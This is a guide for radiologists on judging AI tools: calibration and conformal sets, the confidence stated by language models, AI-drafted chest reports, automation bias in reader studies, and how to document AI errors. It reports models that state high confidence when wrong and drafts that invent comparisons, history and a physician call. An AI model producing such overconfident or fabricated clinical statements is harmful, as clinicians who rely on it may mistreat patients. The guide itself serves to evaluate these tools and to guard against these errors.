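With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, the method works as follows:

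1. For each patient, take the score the model gave to the true answer and subtract it from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For each new patient, keep every answer with a score of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

The man with chest pain has scores of 0.62 for "present" and 0.38 for "absent". Both are above 0.30, so his set contains both answers and the tool has not ruled out either one. A patient with a score of 0.90 for "present" would get only that answer.

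The guarantee is that, across many patients, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true answer, but it doesn't apply to each kind of patient separately. Where pneumothorax is rare, a tool could meet the target by answering "absent" for everyone. A buyer should therefore ask what percentage of sets contain the true answer among patients who have the finding.

The guarantee also requires that new patients and calibration patients resemble each other as if drawn at random from the same population. A new scanner or a different share of sick patients breaks that condition, and repeated images of the same person can break it too. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* explains that treating several recordings from one patient as separate cases can make the results look too good. The same applies to daily radiographs from intensive care.

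Conformal sets can meet the target and still be unhelpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal sets for cervical cell images with the answers that several experts considered reasonable. It concludes that the usual check, whether the set contains the true answer, overestimates performance because it ignores unlikely answers in the set. For organ outlines, *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* turns the sets into maps of doubtful pixels, which a physicist can review before the hospital accepts the tool.

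Abstention means the tool gives no answer when its confidence falls below a limit. The remaining answers are usually more accurate, but the radiologist gets no help with the hard cases. A vendor who quotes accuracy after abstention should also say what share of patients the tool gave no answer for. Abstention doesn't catch errors the tool makes with high confidence, because its confidence in those cases stays above the limit.

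### Confidence stated by language models

A user can gauge a vision-language model's confidence by asking it to state a percentage, by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree, or, if the software allows, by reading the probability the model assigned to the first word of its answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) used the last method, taking the probability of "Yes" for each finding.

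*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two methods on 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases. Each model was asked every question 20 times. The paper also tested a combined score: the share of answers that agree multiplied by their average stated confidence. The last three columns give the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

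| Model | Correct first answers | Confidence stated in first answer | Agreement over 20 answers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The most accurate model's first stated confidence was the least informative, hardly better than chance. Asking repeatedly helped with that model but not with all the others. With 94 cases, most of the differences within a row could be due to chance. Agreement between the repeated answers also can't reveal an error that the model makes 20 times.

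Results on chest radiographs are no more reassuring. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six models about 856 radiographs and had them state their confidence in each response. The ECE was 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, an older open model. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and nearly three-quarters of those fully confident responses contained an error. The labels came from radiologists' reports, as many did at the NIH. Using such labels probably exaggerates the overconfidence but is unlikely to explain an ECE of 0.725.

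On brain MRI, the six models that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 82% to 97% when they were wrong. The most accurate model was also the most confident in its errors. MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical images, detected tumours better than the general model it came from but was no less overconfident. All six performed close to chance when asked which side a lesion was on. These were small models given single slices, so their accuracy is weak evidence about larger products, but the results show that a model can be more accurate or have medical training without being better calibrated.

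A tool's stated confidence sometimes barely varies. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the wrist radiographs. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reported a similar pattern in newer models, whose average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and hardly changed between cases that dermatologists found easy and those they found hard.

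Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and stated confidence may be improving. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence closely matched its accuracy on general multiple-choice questions. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested still newer general models outside radiology, found that 72% of 167 wrong answers carried a stated confidence of at least 80. That share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring. Neither result shows how reliable stated confidence is on radiographs.

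Developers can also train models to state confidence more accurately. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, had MedGemma draft chest radiograph reports and give each a confidence from 0 to 10. They then trained it with a penalty for confidence that didn't match an automated rating of the report. The ECE fell from 0.642 to 0.106. But when three radiologists rated 50 reports, the AUROC for picking out reports acceptable throughout rose only from 0.49 to 0.61. After training, the model gave lower confidence scores overall, but the scores were still a poor guide to which reports to trust.

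A tool's written explanation doesn't make its stated confidence reliable. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence depended little on the reasoning the model had written. A model could write that it should recheck, arrive at the wrong answer and still report high confidence.

### Fluent drafts

Most AI-drafted reports give no confidence score, so clinicians are left to infer confidence from the wording. A radiologist who writes "possible small pneumothorax" is usually expressing doubt. A model may write the same phrase because it was common in the training reports, or it may leave out "possible" without having any stronger evidence.

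Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured wording and accuracy separately in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*. Three chest radiologists rated reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing the source of each report. In the table, "invented information" means anything that a single frontal radiograph couldn't supply, such as the patient's history, a lateral view or a comparison with an earlier image.

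| Source of the report | Good or excellent clarity | Unacceptable, clinically important error | Invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 78% | 13.9% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 83% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Lingshu | 88% | 43.0% | 11.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 78% | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| MedGemma | 70% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| MedVersa | 88% | 25.9% | 12.3% |

Lingshu's reports were clearer than the radiologists' but about three times as likely to contain a serious error. In one case, Lingshu missed a large pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man with chest pain. MedVersa found that pneumothorax but added a made-up statement about communication with a physician.

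AIRead did better than the radiologists, so not all drafting models are unreliable. The comparison somewhat favored AIRead, because residents had written many of the original reports, which were typically five words long. The research team also included someone from the company that makes AIRead.

*Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic built using Mayo's images. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 examinations without knowing whether the model or a radiologist had written them. They accepted 97.4% of the sentences in the model's reports and 97.8% of those in the radiologists' reports. Each report contains many sentences, so the share of reports that needed no change was lower, at 79.4% for the model and 84.5% for the radiologists. Critical errors affected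 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the radiologists' reports.

The drafts left out findings more often than the originals did (12.7% omitted at least one, against 8.0%), while errors within sentences were about equally common in both. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* describes a similar weakness in drafted reports on coronary angiograms. Readers found invented findings about as often in the drafts as in the operators' reports (17% and 14%), but judged twice as many drafts unacceptable (24% and 12%), almost always because the draft missed a narrowing in a major artery.

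### Checking a drafted report

Suppose a tool drafts this report for the man with chest pain: "Small right apical pneumothorax measuring 12 mm, unchanged from the previous study. No pleural effusion." He does have a small pneumothorax, but it is on the left. The tool never received his radiograph from last year, which was clear. The draft names the correct diagnosis, yet a doctor who acted on it might put a drain in the wrong side, or send him home believing that nothing had changed.

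The radiologist should read the images and note the findings before opening the draft, then check each part of it.

| Part of the draft | Check |
|---|---|
| Finding | Locate each abnormality on the image; treat "no effusion" as a claim too |
| Side and position | Compare with the image and its side marker, then make sure the findings and the conclusion agree |
| Measurement | Measure again, and delete any figure that can't be reproduced |
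| Comparison | Open the earlier examination; delete the comparison if there isn't one |
| Lines and tubes | Follow each one to its tip |
| History and communication | Delete symptoms missing from the request and calls that nobody made |
| Omissions | Compare the draft with the notes made beforehand |

Comparisons with earlier images deserve particular suspicion. In a small exploratory review of 22 drafts, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found unsupported comparisons in eight and errors of side or location in three. Some products can't make a genuine comparison. According to an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, the drafting tool in that study considered only the current radiograph. A department should find out which earlier images, if any, its tool receives.

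Omissions are harder to catch because the draft contains nothing to check, which is the main reason for making notes first. Asking a second model to look for errors may help, but when Wang and Li let six models vote on each finding, omissions increased even though invented findings fell by up to 85%.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists would miss errors if they tried to save time by checking only the sentences to which a tool gives low confidence. Even after the model was trained, an automated comparison with the original reports supported only 56% of the sentences to which it gave at least 8 out of 10, compared with 42% of all its sentences. The scores also can't alert radiologists to findings the model leaves out, because it scores only the sentences it writes.

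### Signs of misplaced confidence on a case

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The tool gives almost every case the same high score | Ignore the score and ask the vendor for its calibration table |
| A high score on an image outside the intended use, such as a child's radiograph | Treat the image as not analysed |
| A high score for a finding that is rare in such patients | Convert it using the local table or the prevalence formula |
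| A score just above or just below the threshold | Treat the result as undecided, whether or not there is a flag |
| Very different scores on two radiographs taken minutes apart | Rely on neither; look for a change in rotation, exposure or tubes, and save both |
| A language model gives different answers to the same question, each with high confidence | Disregard the stated confidence and answer the question from the images |
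| A draft includes a comparison, measurement or history that the tool had no source for | Delete it and recheck the whole draft |
| A high score, but no visible finding after a second look | Decide on further imaging from the symptoms and the danger of a miss, and save the case |
| A low score for a finding the radiologist can see | Report the finding and save the case |

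## How AI advice changes the reader's decision

A radiologist who knows that a score is unreliable may still be swayed by it. If "Pneumothorax 62" is on the screen before anyone has read the radiograph of the man with chest pain, the radiologist may start from the tool's answer and look for reasons to change it. Staying too close to the first answer seen is called anchoring, and it can lead to automation bias. Radiologists can also make the opposite error and ignore a tool that is right.

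Researchers study both errors in reader experiments, in which clinicians interpret cases whose diagnosis the researchers already know. Most of these experiments include far more wrong advice than a good tool would give, so that researchers have enough errors to count. The experiments show how readers respond to a wrong suggestion, but not how often patients come to harm.

### When the suggested answer is wrong

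In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, whose main categories run from normal to highly suspicious for cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
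|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, a very experienced radiologist typically rated five or six correctly and an inexperienced one two or three. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

The comparison doesn't include readings made without AI, so it can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. For example, calling a harmless cyst "probably benign" instead of "benign" may lead only to an unnecessary follow-up.

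Experience gave more protection against wrong AI advice in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at scans of the brain's arteries with and without a tool's marks. On scans where the tool had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. But each group made only 30 of these readings in each condition, and the result for experts depends on very few people.

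### When the tool misses a cancer

A tool can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool missed and 14 mammograms without cancer that it wrongly marked.

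On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it (from ten cancers to between five and six). Everyone read the cases without the tool first. Remembering them would have helped in the second session, so memory can't explain the fall.

Part of it may come from a general reluctance to recall women. On the 14 mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers recalled fewer of these women too. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when reading alone, but only two did so when the tool showed three marks, the highest scoring 35%. The readers may have taken such a low score as reassurance.

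In another test set with a high proportion of cancers, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* also found that, with AI support, sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28% in relative terms.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the tool missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the tool and 0.47 without it. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye tracking explained the mechanism. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate is small compared with the loss of nearly half the cancers, and some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

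A narrower visual search isn't always harmful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues) compared how 12 screening radiologists read with and without an AI tool. According to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, the radiologists looked at less of the breast when using the tool but performed better overall.

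Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists other limits of the July experiment. The researchers tested one vendor's tool and included few cases that it had correctly left unmarked, and the readers had little experience with AI. People who use a tool every day may trust it more, or may know its weaknesses better.

### Benefit and harm together

Readers prone to automation bias can still do better with AI overall. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and a tool marks 54 of the cancers and misses six. If the July figures held for those six, radiologists would find about four without the tool and two with it. They would make up for those two missed cancers if the tool raised their detection rate for the other 54 by four percentage points.

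The randomised MASAI trial measured the net effect of AI support in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading, while their reading workload fell by 44% with AI. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). These totals can't show how often a radiologist overlooked a cancer because the tool missed it, but any such losses were smaller than the gains.

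The balance could change if the tool gets worse. Paola Clauser, a breast imaging specialist in Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good tool may miss a change in its performance after a software update.

### Whether explanations help readers reject wrong advice

In theory, a heatmap should protect against automation bias by helping the radiologist notice when the tool is wrong. Several experiments have tested this.

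In one study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States used the history, laboratory results and chest radiograph to judge what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The researchers randomly assigned them to see an AI model's predictions with or without image-based explanations.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
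|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

For the biased model, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of explanations runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The explanations may have had no effect, or they may have restored more than half of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still be less accurate than they were without AI.

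Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Each of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training, read eight chest radiographs with advice that was wrong on two. One group saw a box around the suspicious area, while the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation to imitate a good tool.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example images |
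|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians accept correct advice but did not detectably help them reject wrong advice. Physicians who saw boxes also followed the tool more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they checked its advice less.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit from heatmaps. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs, with either an AI score alone or the same score and a heatmap. Those with heatmaps performed 4.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

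The tool found the lesions on five of the seven affected radiographs, and its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about three of the other 43. Its advice was therefore wrong on only about five images, so much of the gain could have come from radiologists following correct advice more often. The gain was also modest. If performance is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as it is in the paper's figures for the tool, finding one more of the seven lesion images would raise a radiologist's score by about seven points.

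The largest reduction in automation bias was in a Milan experiment led by Pesapane and described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with a tool's suggested category, and with the suggestion plus a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the suggestions by one category. When radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without a heatmap and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.56, a smaller effect than the unadjusted 0.38 calculated from these counts.

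In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases alone or with advice from GPT-4, now an old language model. The advice was a plain diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

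But GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. On cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness did favour the reasoning.

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4's advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. With the ranked list, they followed the top answer 80% of the time. These results give little support to the study's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. The comparisons are rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and the cases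 sometimes differed between formats.

### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Who or what made the explanation | Did it match the wrong advice? | Wrong advice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians | Image-based explanation of a biased model | Yes | 3 of 6 cases | Separate groups |
| 220 physicians | Three radiologists | Yes | 2 of 8 cases | Separate groups |
| Senoner and colleagues | The tool | Yes | About 5 of 50 cases | Separate groups |
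| Milan | The tool, using Grad-CAM | Not stated in AuntMinnieEurope's article | 30% of cases | Same readers, heatmaps last |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | Yes | 4 to 7 of 20 cases | Separate groups |

The answer to the question in the third column could explain the Milan result. Suppose the model rates a mass as suspicious and its heatmap highlights the mass. If the researchers lower the category but keep the original heatmap, the radiologist sees a highlighted mass beside a reassuring category and has reason to doubt the category. A real model error would not produce this mismatch, because the score and the heatmap come from the same calculation. Before relying on the Milan result, a reader needs to know whether the heatmaps came from the unaltered model.

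Session order could also have favoured the heatmaps. By the third session, the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and had spent a whole session with a tool whose suggestions were often slightly wrong. The gap of at least a month between sessions limits their memory of individual cases, but not what they had learned about the tool. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential and does not mention any radiologists taking them in a different order. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* has a similar weakness, since its four radiologists classified the images without help before they used the tool.

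How often the advice is wrong matters because readers adapt to it. Ten correct suggestions in a row, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, encourage trust, but readers may learn to ignore a tool that is wrong half the time. In a hospital, readers may see hundreds of correct results between serious errors, and none of these experiments reproduces that pattern.

The experiments also measure different outcomes. Senoner and colleagues found an overall improvement, which is compatible with the finding that boxes help only when the advice is right.

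*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. Heatmaps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinion of a tool, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts looked more promising in several studies. For the 220 physicians, however, example images did worse than boxes when the advice was correct.

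The reviewers rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Milan experiment, which came out after their search, would fall below it. The larger experiments with separate groups are better evidence, and they suggest that heatmaps and boxes can help readers use correct advice. A department shouldn't count on a heatmap to stop readers following wrong advice unless someone has tested that heatmap on cases the tool gets wrong.

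### Ignoring correct advice

Readers can also make the opposite error and discount correct advice, which Brady and colleagues call algorithmic aversion. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category to about 18% of mammograms even when the AI suggested the correct one. Among the 220 physicians, those given correct advice were still wrong about one time in seven when it came with example images and one time in 14 when it came with boxes.

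Frequent false flags can encourage this error. In the earlier example with 108 flags and nine real findings, a radiologist who rejected every flag without looking at it would usually be right but would get no benefit from the tool.

Readers may also be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from AI. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower when AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI had lower specificity at the chosen threshold.

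### Reading before opening the output

The usual advice is to read the image first and open the tool's output afterwards. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this order with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. Participants who searched the mammogram first, and then always saw the marks, missed fewer cancers overall than those who had the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. The results did not support earlier researchers' fear that people would search carelessly if they knew the marks were coming.

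People who searched before seeing the marks missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% for people who saw the marks immediately. Presumably, some of those who searched first had already made up their minds and dismissed a correct mark.

Whether reading first helps therefore depends on how many cancers the tool marks. Suppose it marks 90 of 100. At the rates above, reading first would lose four or five of those 90, so the radiologist would have to find four or five more of the ten unmarked cancers to make up for them. With a tool that marks only 60, reading first would lose three, and the radiologist would have to find three more of the 40 unmarked cancers. In either case, the radiologist can reduce the loss by looking again at every marked area before rejecting the mark.

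In Milan, reading the images before seeing a wrong suggestion gave radiologists little protection against it. When the suggestion appeared after their first reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), almost the same rate as when it appeared beforehand. The 220 physicians had also opened each radiograph before the advice appeared, but when the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of their answers were right.

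A recorded impression at least shows when the tool has changed someone's mind. For the man with chest pain, "left pneumothorax: unsure" is enough. Pesapane's team suggests documenting this impression as part of a safer workflow, but the Milan figures are not evidence that doing so will prevent bias by itself. The record is mainly useful because the department can later count how often a change of mind was right.

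If recording the impression and then opening the output took ten seconds per radiograph, 100 radiographs would take about 17 extra minutes. A department could limit the routine to findings where an error is dangerous, or to a sample of cases. It also needs to check what the reading list reveals. A triage tool can mark an examination "urgent" without naming the finding, so that the radiologist reads the image without expecting a particular finding.

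### Settling a disagreement

If the radiologist's first reading disagrees with the tool's output, the radiologist needs a reason for the final decision other than the tool's confidence. The table below is a suggestion based on these experiments, none of which tested it.

| First reading | Tool | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Present | No flag | Keep the finding unless a second look at the image gives a reason to drop it |
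| Absent | Flag | Look again at the marked area; change the reading only for a sign that can be named, such as the edge of the lung |
| Unsure | Flag or no flag | Ask a colleague who hasn't seen the output, or choose a further test based on the symptoms and the danger of a miss |
| Absent | No flag | Report as usual, provided that the first search was complete |

The radiologist should keep a note of any disagreement, since it may be worth reporting.

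Reconsidering an examination after the AI tool disagrees may take a radiologist about a minute. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the PRAIM study, measured how long radiologists spent on each examination when they used AI. The median was 30 seconds for examinations that the tool left unclassified and 99 seconds for "safety net" cases, in which the tool prompted the radiologist to reconsider an examination it had classified as suspicious.

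Bringing in other readers takes more staff time. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when AI replaced one of two radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, the number of cases that needed arbitration rose by 38%. In another evaluation the increase was 11%. Both halved the number of human readings done before arbitration, which freed time for the extra arbitration.

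### Images without a flag

The absence of a flag is evidence against a finding, but its strength depends on the tool's sensitivity for that finding. Suppose the tool had not flagged the image of the man with chest pain, and the probability of a pneumothorax was 20% beforehand. With sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the tool's result would reduce that probability to about 3%. If its sensitivity for small pneumothoraces is only 60%, the probability that he has a small one would fall from 20% to only 10%, which is still high enough to justify another test in a patient with sudden chest pain.

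Radiologists tend to read images faster when the tool tags them as normal. In PRAIM, the median reading time for these mammograms was 16 seconds. Many of them were probably easier to read, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI, so the shorter time doesn't prove carelessness. But a department can't guard against the kind of loss that Taib and colleagues found if it can't tell a fast, thorough search from a hurried one.

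One precaution is to finish the usual search before checking for a flag. On a chest radiograph, that search includes the tops of the lungs and the area behind the heart, where findings are easy to miss. In PRAIM, the tool tagged 56.7% of mammography examinations as normal. Reading these as slowly as unclassified ones would add roughly 13 minutes per 100 examinations, judging by the study's median reading times.

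Lowering the threshold is another option. Taib and colleagues say that thresholds for assisted reading should account for the effect of missed cancers. But a lower threshold produces more marks, which slow the reader down. In their experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie.

AI's effect on reading time varies. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists averaged 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the average fell from 21 seconds to 13. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study on chest radiographs, found that readers took longer when boxes were visible from the start. A department that buys a tool to save time should measure reading time locally,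 using its chosen reading order.

### Training readers

Pesapane, who teaches residents in Milan, says that radiologists learned to judge an instrument by its accuracy but not by its effect on the person using it. He proposes nine skills for residents, several of which match the steps above, including reading first, recording disagreements and noticing when they have started to read faster. He would also teach residents to disagree with the tool aloud in meetings and to explain its role to patients. He would judge a course on AI by whether it teaches people to notice when a tool is failing in their own department.

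These are one radiologist's proposals, and knowing about AI may not be enough to resist bad advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's errors still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The training did not fully protect them, but this finding doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Beginners have the most to gain from training. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions that appeared first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Doctors outside radiology may also need training, because they can benefit more from correct advice but have less knowledge to check it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which AI annotations significantly improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors but helped radiologists only slightly.

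Residents also need practice without the tool. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall, but a resident who has always had AI may never have learned to work without it.

Practice cases should mix the tool's misses and false flags with its correct results. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions for the first ten mammograms were correct, and the radiologists then followed many wrong ones. A session with only correct results would resemble those first ten cases, while one with only errors could teach residents to reject everything.

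A teaching hospital could test such a course by randomly assigning residents to take it now or later, then giving both groups new cases with right and wrong advice. Detecting a drop from 36% to 18% in how often residents follow wrong advice would require at least 90 readings with wrong advice in each group, or ten from each of nine residents. In practice it would require more, because readings by the same resident tend to be similar. The hospital should also count how often residents reject correct advice, because a course that only made them distrust the tool would also lower the rate of following wrong advice.

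## Recording an AI error and reporting it

When an AI tool turns out to have been wrong, the radiologist first has to correct the report and phone whoever acted on it. The radiologist then has to save the evidence, preferably the same day, because the viewer may not store the overlay with the images, the vendor may update the software overnight, and running the images through the tool again may overwrite the original result.

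### What to save

| Item | What to record | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A screenshot of the flag, score and overlay, and the time the result arrived | Whether the radiologist could have seen it before signing the report |
| Tool | Product, version and threshold | Whether the problem began with an update or a new setting |
| Image | Scanner model and software version, protocol, view, patient's position | Whether the fault affects only one machine or one kind of image |
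| Reader | Impression before and after seeing the output | Whether the tool changed the reading |
| Reference finding | What CT, surgery or follow-up showed, and how much later | Whether the tool was wrong or the disease appeared afterwards |
| Care | What doctors did, or delayed, because of the output | How urgent the report is and who has to receive it |
| Similar cases | How many, and out of how many examinations | Whether this is a one-off or a pattern |

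If a flag is missing, the error report should also state whether the tool analysed the image at all. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to display the status of each output and the reason for any rejection. If the tool doesn't show this, someone has to check its log.

A radiologist's first impression of an image is hard to reconstruct once the diagnosis is known. If nobody wrote it down at the time, the person reporting the error should state that the radiologist is recalling it from memory. In *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI advises documenting when AI informs a diagnostic decision. A short note made while writing the imaging report is enough.

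It also helps to record what the radiologist saw separately from what may have caused it. The developer can check an observation such as "The heatmap highlighted the chest drain", but a single case can seldom confirm a guess such as "The tool mistook the drain for a pneumothorax".

The American College of Radiology tells practices to keep an inventory of their AI tools that lists each tool's version, deployment date and manufacturer contact. With this inventory in place, the radiologist can send the department's AI lead the examination number, a screenshot and two or three sentences about the error, and the lead fills in the rest.

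### Removing patient details

A screenshot often shows the patient's name in a corner of the image, and sometimes other patients' names on the worklist behind it. The image header, the file name and the text of a drafted report may also identify the patient. Software can reconstruct a patient's face from a head CT. Before anything leaves the hospital, the AI lead should replace identifying details with a case number and keep the list that links case numbers to patients. The developer can then ask questions about the case without knowing who the patient is.

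De-identification software can also remove details the developer may need, such as the protocol name or the scanner's serial number. It often removes dates too, so the report should give intervals, such as "CT four hours later".

### A useful report and a useless one

Suppose a radiologist writes, "AI wrong again. Missed a pneumothorax." The developer can't tell which image this was, which version read it or whether the tool analysed it at all. Here is a useful report of the same invented event:

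| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Event | Case 41: no flag for a left pneumothorax |
| Output | Status "analysed", pneumothorax score 0.41, threshold 0.50. The result arrived eight minutes before the radiologist signed the report |
| Tool | Version 3.2, which replaced 3.1 six weeks earlier |
| Image | Portable frontal chest radiograph, patient lying down. Scanner details are in the attached file |
| Reader | Before: "left pneumothorax: unsure". After: "no pneumothorax". The radiologist recorded both at the time |
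| Reference finding | CT four hours later showed a left pneumothorax. A second radiologist, who hadn't seen the CT, found its edge on the original radiograph |
| Care | Treatment started about four hours late. The patient became breathless and needed a chest drain |
| Similar cases | Two other misses in 900 portable radiographs since the update, and none in the 900 before it |
| Question | What does version 3.1 score on these three images? |

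The score and status show that the model received the image and scored it below the threshold. The second radiologist's reading makes it unlikely that the pneumothorax developed only after the radiograph. The two impressions suggest, but can't prove, that the missing flag influenced the radiologist.

Three similar misses after the update are weak evidence against it. If the update made no difference, all three would still fall after it by chance one time in eight. The developer can test this much better by rerunning both versions on the three images. The number of examinations is also useful, because regulators rarely have it. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* gives missing information on how often people use a device as one reason why reports alone can't show how common a problem is.

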